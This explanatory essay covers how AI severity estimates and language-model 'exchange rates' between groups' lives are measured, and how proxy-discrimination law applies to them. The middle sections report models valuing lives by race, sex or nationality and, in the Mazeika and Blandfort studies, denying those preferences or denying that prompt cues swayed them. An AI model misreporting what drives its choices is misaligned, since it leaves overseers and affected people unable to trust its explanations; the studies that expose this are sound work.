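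Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds within a level may not be equivalent. They needed a common scale to compare such different harms, and did not intend it to put a monetary value on lives. Still, the thresholds affect the results. Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and the researchers warn that small changes to the definitions could move individual risks across the 10% line.

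A threshold in dollars also gives more weight to losses in rich countries. If an AI failure cost 10 million people a year's income of $50,000 each, the loss would be $500 billion, well above the threshold. If they earned $2,000, the loss would be $20 billion, well below it, even though the second group might go hungry. The experts could still call the second case catastrophic because of deaths or social damage, but not on the financial measure. Income could therefore stand in for nationality, much as the cost of care did for illness in the hospital algorithm.

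The scale had no heading for harm to AI systems, although AI welfare was one of the 24 risks. The researchers told the experts to adapt the heading for human and civil rights. Several experts replied that their ratings reflected uncertainty about this approach, not a judgment of how important the risk was.

### Language models as judges of severity

Since human ratings are slow and expensive, some researchers use language models as the raters. *UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used several models to estimate how serious a wrong answer would be for each of 15,000 test questions from fields such as medicine, law and programming. The models were shown four questions at a time and chose the ones where a wrong answer would have the most and least serious consequences. A statistical model converted these choices into a severity score for each question, ranging from 0.07 to 105.

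The choices determine only the ratios between the penalties, so Lei and colleagues also had to set the scale. They gave the median question a penalty of 2, meaning a wrong answer to it loses twice as much as a correct answer gains. They justified this partly with research finding that people weigh monetary losses about twice as heavily as equal gains.

These costs affect when a model should answer at all. It does best to answer when the probability that it is right, p, meets this condition:

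p ≥ (L − C) / (1 + L)

L is the penalty for a wrong answer, and C is the penalty for refusing a question the model could have answered. The researchers set C at 2 in their main tests. With that setting, the model should be at least 50% confident to answer a question when L is 5, and at least 86% confident when L is 20.

The judges had to imagine that "an ordinary adult" would rely on the wrong answer. This is reasonable for many questions, but it can understate the harm to people with unusual needs. Suppose someone asks whether an airline will accept a certain wheelchair battery. A judge picturing an ordinary adult might see a minor inconvenience and rate the harm at 5, but 20 might be closer for a traveler who would be stranded without the wheelchair. A model using the lower rating would answer at only 60% confidence, although the traveler would be better off if it declined.

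To test whether people agreed with the models, the researchers asked 25 master's and doctoral students to make the same kind of comparison for 1,500 of the questions, with three students judging each set of four. The students' ranking had a correlation of 0.71 with the models' ranking, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. Agreement increased as the researchers pooled more judgments from either the students or the models, which supports averaging them. The two rankings also tended to agree among questions from the same source, so the overall agreement did not come only from placing medical questions above trivia.

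This is fairly good evidence that the models' ranking resembles the average opinion of these students, but it reveals little about any particular group. Suppose that 75 of the 1,500 questions, or 5%, matter mainly to disabled people. The students rank these 75 as the most serious of all, and the models rank them as the least serious. If the two rankings put all the other questions in the same order, and the 75 in the same order among themselves, the correlation is:

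1 − 6 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.715

That is practically the published figure. Nothing suggests that the models made such an error, and the real disagreements may be spread evenly across all kinds of questions, but the overall correlation would look the same in both cases. It also wouldn't reveal any error that the students and the models shared. If neither realized what a wrong answer about a wheelchair battery could do to a traveler, both would rank the question low, and the correlation would go up.

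## How language models trade off lives between groups

A language model may judge the same outcome more or less serious depending on who suffers it. To check for this, researchers ask a model to choose between saving varying numbers of people from two groups, and use its choices to estimate the numbers at which it would pick each group equally often. The ratio of those numbers is an exchange rate, which is how many lives in one group are equivalent to one life in the other, based on the model's choices.

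In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) calculated that OpenAI's GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Some later studies have reported larger gaps between groups and others almost none, partly because they asked the question in different ways.

### From forced choices to an exchange rate

The researchers start with forced choices, in which they describe two outcomes, such as saving a certain number of people in one country or in another, and tell the model to answer only "A" or "B". They usually ask each question ten times and present the outcomes in both orders, because some models tend to pick a particular letter when they have no clear preference.

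Next, they fit a utility to each outcome, which is a number for how strongly the model favors it. Models do not always give the same answer, so the utility varies around an average μ with a variance σ². The probability that the model chooses outcome x over outcome y is:

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the difference into a probability. The probability is 50% when the two averages are equal and approaches 100% as x's average rises further above the other.

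Finally, they fit a curve for each group that relates utility to the number of people saved, N:

U(N) = a ln(N) + b

Here b is the utility of saving one person, and a sets how quickly utility rises with the number of people saved. Because the curve is logarithmic, saving 10 people instead of 1 adds as much utility as saving 100 instead of 10.

For example, suppose the curves for two countries are:

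- **Japanese lives:** U(N) = 0.3 ln(N) + 1.00
- **American lives:** U(N) = 0.3 ln(N) + 0.31

One Japanese life has a utility of 1.00, since ln(1) is 0. To find the number of American lives with the same utility, solve 0.3 ln(N) + 0.31 = 1.00. This gives ln(N) = 2.3, so N is about 10. If every outcome has a variance of 0.5, the model would choose as follows:

| American lives, against one Japanese life | Utility of the American lives | Chance that the model saves the Japanese person |
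|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | about 75% |
| 10 | 1.00 | about 50% |
| 100 | 1.69 | about 25% |

A rate of ten to one therefore does not mean that the model always prefers one Japanese person to nine Americans. The rate also depends heavily on a. When two groups have the same a, the exchange rate is e raised to the power of (difference in b) / a. With the same difference of 0.69, doubling a to 0.6 lowers the rate from 10 to about 3, and halving it to 0.15 raises the rate to about 100. A modest preference between groups can therefore produce an extreme exchange rate if the model's choices depend only weakly on the number of people.

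### Results for nationality, race and sex

GPT-4o's choices implied that it valued lives in Pakistan above lives in China, and lives in China well above lives in the United States. They also implied that it valued one atheist life about as much as ten Christian lives. Mazeika and colleagues noted that the model may deny such preferences when asked directly. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-4o several times, so these figures are mainly of historical interest.

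In October 2025 the blogger Arctotherium applied a similar method to newer models, asking about saving people from terminal illness. The results covered race, sex and immigration status:

| Model | Comparison | Exchange rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | White people for one Black person | 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | White people for one South Asian person | 18 |
| GPT-5 | White people for one person of another race | about 20 |
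| GPT-5 Mini | men for one woman | 4.35 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | men for one woman | about 1.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | skilled immigrants for one native-born American | 4.33 |

Grok 4 Fast, from Elon Musk's company xAI, came close to treating races and sexes equally.

The immigration results suggest that the wording of a label can affect a model's valuation more than who the label describes. Of the immigration categories tested, Claude Haiku 4.5 valued "undocumented immigrants" most and "illegal aliens" second-least, although the two terms refer to largely the same people. The model may have been responding to the tone of each phrase, and the same could be true of some of the racial labels.

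Sainath (2026), in *Convergent Demographic Utility Hierarchies*, tested how three small models ranked 15 groups defined by race, sex or both, using questions from eight areas of policy. All three ranked marginalized groups highest and dominant groups lowest. Adding the separate gaps for race and sex overestimated the largest combined gap by 26% to 40%. For instance, if the separate gaps were 2 points and 1 point, the combined gap would be 2.1 to 2.4 points, not 3.

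Sainath found the same ranking in the base models, before developers had trained them to follow instructions. This suggests that the ranking comes from the text the models first learned from. Training the models to follow instructions then made the ranking several times stronger.

The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS AI Values Dashboard* covers more recent models, including Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.3. It ranks prominent people, companies and countries, but does not measure trade-offs between lives. The country rankings come from questions about which country the model trusts more to be a force for good and whose growing influence it would welcome more. A model could rank a country low on these questions and still value its citizens' lives as much as anyone else's.

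The dashboard's scores also differ from exchange rates because they use the Elo scale from chess, on which a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of comparisons. A country could get a very high score by winning nearly every comparison by a narrow margin.

### Adding a neutral option

Forced choices prevent a model from answering that lives are equally valuable. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested how much this matters by asking GPT-4o about the same 11 countries with and without a neutral option. On a four-point scale with no neutral answer, the model favored some countries over others. When they added a fifth option, "no preference", the model chose it for every pair of countries.

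This seriously challenges the claim that GPT-4o has deep-seated national preferences, but it doesn't prove that the model has none. People sometimes choose a neutral answer to avoid seeming prejudiced, and developers may have trained the model to avoid ranking nationalities openly. Khan and colleagues also averaged answers on a scale rather than calculating exchange rates.

Mazeika and colleagues' method allows for indifference. They found that models without a preference between two options often pick the same letter every time. Averaging the answers over both orders of the options turns this into a 50–50 split, so any preference that remains is more than a habit of answering "A".

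It could still be a tie-breaker. A model that values all lives equally but favors Japan in a tie would still save two Americans over one Japanese person. A useful test would therefore offer "no preference" as an answer when the numbers are unequal. If the choice is between one person and ten, valuing lives equally means saving the ten, wherever they live. A model that still answered "no preference" would be declining to compare the groups rather than valuing their members equally.

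### How the surrounding task changes the answers

In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) gave five models the same choices while the models were writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, and again with no writing task. The choices covered 50 outcomes, including preventing a death in each of seven regions, receiving money and preventing a nuclear war.

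The overall order of the outcomes was very similar across tasks, with an average correlation of 0.96, but 61% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two tasks. The exchange rates were less stable. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the five settings was 2.47 times the lowest. The rate between money and human life varied by a factor of about 1.9.

Trhlik and colleagues divide one outcome's utility by another's instead of comparing numbers of people, so their rates are not directly comparable with the figure of ten American lives. These ratios can change sharply when a utility is close to zero. If the denominator falls from 0.10 to 0.05, for example, the ratio doubles. This may explain some of the most extreme shifts.

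Rates based on numbers of people can be just as fragile. In the worked example, halving the gap between the Japanese and American curves would lower the rate from 10 to about 3.

Adding a single sentence to the prompt can also change which group a model chooses to save. In *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026) had models choose between saving two groups of one to ten people. The groups differed from each other in sex, age, wealth, nationality or handedness. The researchers then added a short cue in favor of one group, such as the user's preference or a supposed survey result, and repeated the test with a matching cue for the other group.

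Adding a cue changed how often the model chose a group by an average of 15 percentage points. Repeating the questions without a cue changed it by only 1.1 points, so random variation cannot explain the effect. In 44% of the cases where a model had seemed neutral, it was easier to push toward one group than the other. A neutral result in a test without cues doesn't guarantee neutral behavior once a user expresses an opinion.

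About 18% of the significant effects went in the opposite direction from the cue. When the researchers asked about such cases, including some from a second benchmark, the models usually identified the cue but denied that it had affected their choice. A model's own explanation is therefore poor evidence of what influenced it.

Mazeika has said that letting models reason before they answer brings exchange rates much closer to 1. In Blandfort and colleagues' life-saving test, reasoning made models less sensitive to emotional appeals and users' preferences, but much more sensitive to examples in which someone had already favored one group.

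### Choosing between applicants and patients

*Fairness in AI Decisions About People* (Rozado, 2026) found much smaller gaps in models' choices between similar people than an exchange rate of 8 or 20 would seem to imply. Twenty models read documents about two people and chose one for a benefit such as a promotion, a mortgage or an organ transplant. Each pair of documents appeared twice, with the labels for sex or ethnicity swapped.

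The models chose White candidates slightly less often than others, but the association was tiny, at 0.035 on a scale from 0 to 1. It disappeared when Rozado removed the ethnicity field, even though the candidates' names could still hint at their ethnicity. When choosing between a woman and a man, the models chose the woman 56.4% of the time, and 54.1% after he removed the field for sex. There was no significant difference between the sexes in the two medical scenarios, emergency triage and transplants.

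The order of the documents mattered about as much as sex did. In the tests on sex, the first candidate won 57.2% of the time.

These results are good evidence that extreme exchange rates do not carry over directly to decisions based on detailed files, but weaker evidence about cases where two patients have similarly urgent needs. If one patient's file is clearly more urgent, a model will choose it under either label, and the label will appear to have no effect.

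In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave nine older models kidney allocation choices that people had made in earlier studies. In one experiment, the two patients differed in age, drinking habits or number of dependents. Like most people, the models generally favored younger patients and lighter drinkers. They disagreed about dependents, and Claude 3.5 Haiku preferred patients with fewer of them.

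The models also gave much more uniform answers than people did. Across the scenarios, 17% of human answers went against the majority, compared with 0.2% to 6% for the models in the published comparison. A hospital that repeatedly asked one model would therefore see little sign that reasonable people disagree.

The models rarely chose a coin flip or a similar option when the researchers offered one. GPT-4o was among these models, yet it had always chosen "no preference" when Khan and colleagues asked about nationality. Offering a neutral option therefore doesn't make a model neutral about every trait. One possible reason is that models have learned to avoid ranking people by nationality but treat age and drinking as acceptable grounds for a decision.

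Newer models may treat drinking differently. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) tested 12 models on cases in which one of two kidney patients had drunk heavily, smoked, used drugs or eaten badly. People and models held that patient about equally responsible for the behavior, with average ratings of 4.42 and 4.43 on a five-point scale. But most people gave the kidney to the other patient, while the models usually chose between the two at random.

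Reasoning made most model families assign patients more responsibility, but did not make them more willing to act on it. A model's moral judgment of a patient therefore poorly predicted how it would allocate a kidney. The two kidney studies used different models, cases and answer options, so it is unclear which of these differences explains the change.

How a model treats drinking can also matter for disability discrimination, since federal officials treated alcoholism as a disability when they rejected Oregon's list.

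In *Investigating LLMs in Clinical Triage*, Lee, Shang and colleagues (2025) made 12 copies of each of a set of real emergency records, changing only the patient's sex and race, and asked models to rate urgency from 1 (critical) to 5 (not urgent). The table shows average ratings for two of the groups. A lower number means faster care.

| Model and prompt | White men | Black women |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, direct answer | 3.05 | 2.58 |
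| GPT-4o mini, step-by-step reasoning | 2.74 | 2.63 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, direct answer | 3.10 | 2.52 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, step-by-step reasoning | 3.05 | 3.02 |
| o3-mini, a reasoning model | 2.86 | 2.87 |

When Claude 3 Sonnet answered directly, it rated Black women more than half a level higher in urgency than White men with identical records. The gap nearly disappeared when the model reasoned before answering. Gemini 2.0 Flash and o3-mini showed no significant differences by race or sex.

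Some differences between the sexes could be medically reasonable, because the same symptom can point to different illnesses in men and women. That explanation is less convincing when the gap depends on whether the model writes out its reasoning. All these models are now old, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones, but the method shows directly whether a label changes a decision.

### The value of an hour

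Models can also put different values on people's time. *A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time* (He, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) asked five models whether a user should accept money for a one-hour delay to an appointment. The researchers varied the offer from $1 to $25 and the user's country across 193 countries, then estimated the lowest payment each model would accept.

| Model | Average for Africa | Average for Europe | Europe relative to Africa |
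|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | $1.10 | $6.30 | 5.7 times |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $2.30 | $6.60 | 2.9 times |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | $4.60 | $8.80 | 1.9 times |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $13.10 | $20.70 | 1.6 times |
| Mistral Large 3 | $16.50 | $18.50 | 1.1 times |

All five models assigned the highest value to Europeans' time, and four of them assigned the lowest to Africans'. Average income explained more than 80% of the variation between countries for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The other three models were more sensitive to the prompt's wording. With one version, Mistral Large 3 gave all 193 countries the maximum of $25.

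A model could reasonably accept less money on behalf of a user in a poorer country. Five dollars usually buys more there and makes up a larger share of a day's pay, so the user might be glad to take it. The same figures would be much harder to defend as severity weights. A scheduling program that used GLM-5.2's averages to minimize the cost of delays would make five Africans wait an hour each (a total of $5.50) to spare one European the same wait ($6.30).

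These results are roughly the opposite of GPT-4o's choices about lives, which favored Pakistanis over Americans. The studies used different models, so the contrast is only suggestive, but it is a reason to doubt that models apply one ranking of nationalities to every kind of harm.

### Stable priorities or products of the question

Mazeika and colleagues argue that large models have real and increasingly coherent values. The largest models they tested contradicted themselves in fewer than 1% of sampled sets of three outcomes, for example by preferring x to y, y to z and z to x. The models' rankings also stayed similar when the researchers translated the questions into other languages, added typing errors or changed the option labels. The researchers could also estimate an outcome's utility from a model's internal activity, which suggests that the preferences form at least partly before the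 model writes its answer.

However, high agreement across hundreds of varied outcomes is weak evidence that any particular exchange rate is stable. Almost any sensible ranking will put curing a disease above receiving $10, and easy comparisons like this raise the overall correlation. Trhlik and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.96 across all outcomes, but for outcomes about human lives, the correlation between the two most different settings averaged 0.71 across the models and was 0.42 for one model.

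Khan and colleagues conclude that models largely construct their answers in response to the question's format. This fits the effects of neutral options, writing tasks and labels such as "illegal aliens". It explains less well why Sainath's three models produced the same ranking, or why that ranking was present before instruction training. A plausible middle position is that models learn broad associations with different groups from their training text, and that the question determines how strongly those associations affect an answer.

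Evidence about how models behave in tasks is still limited. Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest utility just over 60% of the time, and one small model did so 37% of the time. These answers show some consistency, but naming a painting is very different from allocating medical care.

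*A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) comes closer to ordinary use by collecting 506 everyday decisions in which models showed significant bias while playing people of different races, gender identities and political views. Because it includes only scenarios where bias appeared, it cannot be used to estimate how common such bias is. Some of the differences may also come from the role-playing.

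A stronger test would measure a model's exchange rate and then give the same model a realistic task with the same groups. If it traded ten Americans for one Japanese person in forced choices, it should change which group it favors at around the same ratio when it allocates vaccines or plans a rescue. That ratio should also stay roughly the same when researchers use a different name for a group or let the model reason first. If the ratio varied widely, the original rate would mostly reflect how the question was asked.

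Researchers could also alter the model's internal activity. Sainath found a pattern in this activity that predicted the ranking of groups even from neutral sentences. If weakening that pattern changed which patients the model put first, this would be good evidence that the ranking affects the model's decisions.

A preference that changes with the prompt can still harm people. If a hospital had used Claude 3 Sonnet with the direct prompt, White men could have waited longer than Black women with identical records, even though the gap nearly disappeared under a different prompt.

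## When a severity estimate is a proxy for a protected trait

Researchers gave the language models in these experiments each person's race, sex or nationality, so it was clear which trait might be affecting the answers. A trait's influence is less obvious in a quality weight for wheelchair use, a prediction of medical costs or a five-year limit on survival. People often call such estimates proxies. In some legal systems, treating people worse because of a close enough proxy counts as treating them worse because of the trait itself. But scholars define a proxy in several ways, and whether these three estimates count as proxies depends on the definition.

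### Correlation and use

Under the simplest definition, a variable is a proxy for a protected trait if it correlates with the trait. Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, surveys competing definitions without endorsing one, and gives a strong counterexample to the simplest. A genetic test for the sickle-cell allele correlates with race, but a doctor who uses the result to predict sickle cell anemia is relying on the gene that causes the disease, so it would be odd to call the test a proxy for race.

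Correlation also depends on which people an auditor counts. Tschantz imagines hiring software with an input that correlates strongly with a protected trait in the United States as a whole, not at all in Georgia, and strongly again in Atlanta. An input can also predict a trait better when combined with other inputs. The language someone speaks at home is a much better guide to whether they are an immigrant when the program also uses their country of residence.

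Many definitions therefore also require that the variable affect the decision. An auditor can check this by changing only that variable and seeing whether the output changes. This requirement excludes variables that correlate with a protected trait but that the program ignores. The sickle-cell test is not excluded, because it correlates with race and also determines the prediction.

It also does not clear another of Tschantz's examples, a gym with separate locker rooms for men and women. A program uses each member's locker room to predict which exit they will use. The locker room reveals the member's sex and determines the prediction, but it is useful only because it shows which exit is closer.

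### Variables that are useful because they track a trait

In *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, the law professors Prince and Schwarcz (2020) define proxy discrimination as a neutral practice that disproportionately harms a protected group and whose usefulness comes "at least in part" from that disproportionate effect.

They imagine a life insurer whose program charges more to members of a Facebook group that campaigns for African Americans to have better access to tests for BRCA variants, which greatly raise the risk of some cancers. Membership predicts insurance claims because members are more likely to come from families with these variants. If the insurer added genetic information to the model, membership would probably stop predicting claims, so it is a proxy for genetic information. If the insurer added race instead, membership would predict claims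 just as well, so on this definition it is not a proxy for race, even if Black customers pay more as a result.

Fagan (2025), in *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions*, gives a numerical example of the same idea. A bank's model explains all the variation in loan defaults by whether customers changed their last name and how many joint bank accounts they have, with each factor accounting for half. When a statistician adds marital status to the model, it explains all the variation and the other two factors contribute nothing.

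This definition handles the sickle-cell test well, since the test would be just as useful to a doctor who knew the patient's race. The locker room example is harder for it to handle. Sex and locker room carry the same information, so adding either one to the model makes the other redundant. Determining which one explains the choice of exit therefore requires knowing how the building is laid out, because the statistics cannot show it.

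*Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard* (Hellman, 2025) gives a more damaging counterexample, a lender whose program relies on ZIP codes. ZIP codes also track wealth and income, so they would still predict repayment if the lender controlled for race, which means the most familiar example of a proxy fails the test.

Hellman reads the definition as requiring that a variable's predictive power come only from its link to the trait. Prince and Schwarcz's own wording is looser, requiring only that it come from that link "at least in part." Under that wording, ZIP codes qualify if adding race to the model makes them even slightly less predictive, but so would a great many ordinary variables.

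### History, intention and social meaning

Removing a trait from the data does not necessarily remove the bias. Johnson argues in *Algorithmic Bias* that bias can emerge from seemingly innocuous patterns of information processing. Her later paper, *The Hard Proxy Problem* (2025), offers a theory of what makes a feature a proxy. As Hellman explains it, a feature is a proxy for a group if it picks out the people it does because of a chain of causes that began with discrimination against that group. ZIP codes qualify because of the history of housing segregation. On this theory, a feature can be a proxy even if it does not correlate with the trait today.

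Hellman's counterexample is a Facebook support group for people with a genetic disease. An insurer that charged members more would in effect be charging them for their genes. But patients would seek each other out even in a society that had never discriminated against them, so membership would not count as a proxy if a proxy's link to the protected trait had to result from past discrimination.

Under American constitutional law, whether a neutral law discriminates depends on the intention behind it. In *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979), the Supreme Court considered a state law that gave veterans a lifetime preference for civil service jobs, when 97.7% of veterans were men. The Court held that this was sex discrimination only if legislators had chosen the preference because of its effect on women, not merely in spite of it. By this standard, the variables in a trained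 model would almost never count as proxies, because developers rarely choose a variable in order to exclude a group.

Hellman argues that each definition describes a real way of using the word "proxy", and that studying the word alone can't show which is right. People want to know whether to judge a decision based on the variable as if it were based on the trait. That depends on what discrimination is and why the law protects some traits and not others.

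In her own view, discrimination occurs when a trait causes worse treatment, and the law protects traits such as race and sex because treating people differently on those grounds is more likely to demean them. A variable is therefore a proxy if it is causally connected to the trait and using it expresses much the same thing as using the trait itself. Marking down job applicants who went to Wellesley, a women's college, meets this standard. Preferring students whose parents did not go to college does not meet it, even if a university does so to admit more Black and Latino students. Using ZIP codes in lending is a closer case, but it plausibly qualifies because the history of redlining is so well known.

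The weakness of this view is that many variables in a trained model have no social meaning. Few people would see a message about race in the number of specialist visits a patient made last year, even if it pushed Black patients far down a list. *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy* agrees that the choice of definition is normative and notes that courts have chosen inconsistently, calling location and ancestry proxies for race but not certain hairstyles strongly associated with it.

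Thomsen argues in *Algorithmic Indirect Discrimination, Fairness and Harm* that indirect discrimination by an algorithm is morally bad when, and because, it causes harm. This approach is sensible for algorithms that assess loan or job applications, but it helps less with a model that estimates the severity of harm. Measuring the harm such a model causes requires severity weights, which are what people disagree about.

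### The tests applied to three severity estimates

The table applies each test to the number assigned to a patient: a QALY total that includes a low weight for wheelchair use, a predicted cost, or a survival gain counted over five years.

| Test | QALYs and disability | Predicted cost and race | Five-year survival gain and age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlates with the trait | yes | yes, among equally sick patients | yes |
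| Correlates and affects the decision | yes | yes | yes |
| Useful because it tracks the trait | yes | mostly no | no |
| Results from past discrimination | partly | probably | no |
| Chosen in order to disadvantage the group | no evidence | no evidence | no evidence |
| Similar social meaning to the trait | yes | probably not | doubtful |

The weight for wheelchair use describes part of a disability, so it may be misleading to say that it stands in for one. Hellman concludes that an employer's refusal to hire wheelchair users should be judged as disability discrimination whether wheelchair use is a proxy for disability or an aspect of it. The same reasoning applies to the weight. The historical test fits less well because some people would need wheelchairs in any society, even though prejudice may have lowered the survey ratings and inaccessible buildings make life harder for wheelchair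 users.

Cost is the example people most often call a proxy for race, but it mostly does not count as one under Prince and Schwarcz's test. One year's spending predicts the next year's mainly because illnesses last, so adding race to the model would probably leave past spending almost as useful. The historical test more naturally counts cost as a proxy, because unequal access to care probably has roots in discrimination, although the 2019 study did not establish the cause.

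Cost was also the hospital algorithm's target, but most definitions of a proxy are about inputs. Tschantz accepts that an imperfect target raises concerns about fairness but treats it as a different problem. His example is a parole board that wants to know who will reoffend but has to predict who will be reconvicted, although some offenders are never caught and some convictions are mistaken. In the hospital algorithm the two problems were connected, because cost came to track race by being a less accurate measure of illness for Black patients.

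The five-year limit on the liver score disadvantages many young patients because of how the score is calculated, and would do so even in a society with no history of age discrimination. Its developers chose the limit because they lacked longer records. The score already includes the patient's age as an input, so the limit is not a hidden way of adding it. The limit is a proxy for age only under the tests based on correlation, although it can rank young patients below older ones who have far less to gain. A severity estimate can therefore seriously harm a group without being a proxy for it in most senses of the word.

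### Whether a weight can be a proxy

A severity weight is the same for everyone, unlike a variable such as a ZIP code, so it cannot correlate with a protected trait. On the simplest definition, then, a weight is never a proxy.

What can correlate with disability is the label that the weight applies to. In the repair example, let x be 1 for residents affected by the lift outage and 0 for everyone else, and let w be the weight. Each resident's estimated harm from the outage is w × x. For any positive weight:

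Correlation(w × x, disability) = Correlation(x, disability)

Changing the weight from 0.3 to 0.03 leaves this correlation unchanged but sends the crew to the broadband line. A test based on correlation cannot distinguish the two weights.

The result of the test for use does depend on the weight, but the test can pass the most damaging weight, which is zero. If the company gave lift outages that weight, raising the number of stranded residents from 100 to 1,000 would not change the schedule. An auditor would conclude that the program did not use lift outages and so could not be using them as a proxy.

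The word "proxy" makes more sense when applied to the label and the weight together. The label "lift outage" picks out a group that includes many wheelchair users, and the weight determines how that group fares. Prince and Schwarcz's definition allows for this because it covers any "practice", not just an input. Intention can also make a weight a proxy. A manager who set the lift weight at 0.03 to give wheelchair users less service would be using it as a proxy, but an engineer who took the same figure from a survey would not.

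Another approach is to ignore the inputs and weights and examine the decisions. Swisher, in *Classifying and Countering AI Proxy Discrimination*, proposes that a system should be presumed discriminatory if its output reveals too much about a protected trait. The measure is mutual information, which is zero when knowing one thing gives no clue to another:

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) × log₂[p(x, y) / (p(x) × p(y))]

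In Swisher's example, a program recommends 400 of 500 White applicants and 100 of 500 Black applicants. The mutual information between race and the decision is about 0.278 bits, where 1 bit would mean that the decision revealed race perfectly. Swisher suggests a limit such as 0.1 bits, or 10% of the maximum for the trait.

This would catch a discriminatory weight, including a weight of zero, but it works poorly for small groups. Suppose 1% of patients use wheelchairs, and a program refuses treatment to 50% of them and 10% of everyone else. The mutual information is only 0.007 bits, or 9% of the 0.081-bit maximum for a group this small, so the program would pass under either limit. Comparing the two groups' refusal rates would reveal the problem.

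### The law in the United States

The leading Supreme Court case on neutral rules that disadvantage disabled people is *Alexander v. Choate* (1985). To save money, Tennessee planned to cut the number of hospital days its Medicaid program covered each year from 20 to 14. In the 1979–80 budget year, 27.4% of disabled patients who used hospital services had needed more than 14 days, compared with 7.8% of other patients. Disabled patients sued under Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act.

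The Court ruled unanimously for the state. It assumed that Section 504 covers at least some unintentional discrimination, and said that disabled people must have meaningful access to the benefits a state offers. But it defined the benefit here as 14 days of care, rather than as enough care to meet each person's needs, and disabled patients had the same access to those 14 days as everyone else. The Court also noted that the limit did not depend on any test, judgment or trait that disabled people were less likely to meet or have.

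A health-state weight is a judgment about disability, and disabled people score lower on it by design, so *Choate* is a weak defense for using one. A fixed time horizon is more like the 14-day hospital limit that *Choate* upheld in Tennessee. HHS made a similar distinction when it rejected Oregon's survey but let the state consider costs. Since 2024, some of these cases can be resolved without arguing about proxies, because HHS's Section 84.57 prohibits discounting the value of extending life because of disability.

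Another 2024 rule, 45 CFR 92.210, deals directly with software. It implements Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which prohibits discrimination by race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programs that receive federal money. Under the rule, these programs may not discriminate through "patient care decision support tools", a term that covers both algorithms and paper checklists. Since May 2025 they have also had to make reasonable efforts to find out which of their tools use inputs that measure a protected trait, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one.

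The duty to look for risky tools applies to tools with inputs that measure a protected trait, which makes it less useful against proxies. A tool that asks about mobility would be covered, since the question arguably measures disability, but medical cost does not measure race. A hospital would still have had to review the care-management algorithm because it used age and sex, but nothing in the rule's wording would have led the hospital to examine cost as a source of racial bias. Swisher notes that HHS declined to address proxy discrimination explicitly. Swisher's 2026 essay still cites the rule as part of the federal code.

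Federal enforcement has meanwhile moved away from unintentional discrimination. In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, that told federal agencies to deprioritize disparate-impact cases. Besides the Title VI changes at the Justice Department and HHS, the Department of Housing and Urban Development proposed in January 2026 to repeal its disparate-impact rules and leave disparate-impact questions to the courts.

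Workers can still bring disparate-impact claims, because Congress wrote this liability into employment law. Swisher describes the case of Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, who applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's screening software and was rejected each time. The court dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination, but his disparate-impact claims were still pending when Swisher wrote. In May 2026 the court denied Mobley access to Workday's bias-testing data because it accepted that the testing was part of the advice of Workday's lawyers. Anyone who sued over a severity model could have the same trouble finding out how its weights affect different groups.

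The federal government still uses the idea of a proxy, but now applies it mainly to intentional choices. Hellman quotes a July 2025 memorandum in which the attorney general advised recipients of federal money that neutral criteria acting as proxies are unlawful if the intention is to advantage or disadvantage people by a protected characteristic. This could create difficulties for hospitals that try to correct a biased model. A hospital that switches the model's target from cost to chronic conditions to find sicker patients should be safe, but officials who followed the memorandum might call the same change discrimination if the hospital made it to enroll more Black patients. The memorandum is guidance, and courts have not settled the question.

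### The law in the European Union and Britain

European law does not require intent, so a proxy can more easily amount to direct discrimination. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) argues that an algorithm discriminates directly if it uses a criterion that is "inextricably linked" to a protected trait and that criterion significantly influences someone's worse treatment. A company generally cannot defend direct discrimination as proportionate, and accuracy does not excuse it either. In 2011 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that insurers could not set premiums by sex, although sex helps to predict claims.

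Courts have found pregnancy inextricably linked to sex, and marriage to sexual orientation in countries where same-sex couples cannot marry. British judges require an exact correspondence, meaning everyone the criterion disadvantages must have the trait. In the standard case, a swimming pool gave free entry to people who had reached the state pension age, then 60 for women and 65 for men. The policy disadvantaged only men, so it discriminated directly, even though it did not affect most men.

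The EU court has been less strict about how exact the correspondence must be. It held that an employer's ban on all visible religious, political and philosophical signs was not direct discrimination, but that a ban on only large, conspicuous signs could be, because some religions require head coverings. The correspondence was not exact, since people may also wear large political signs.

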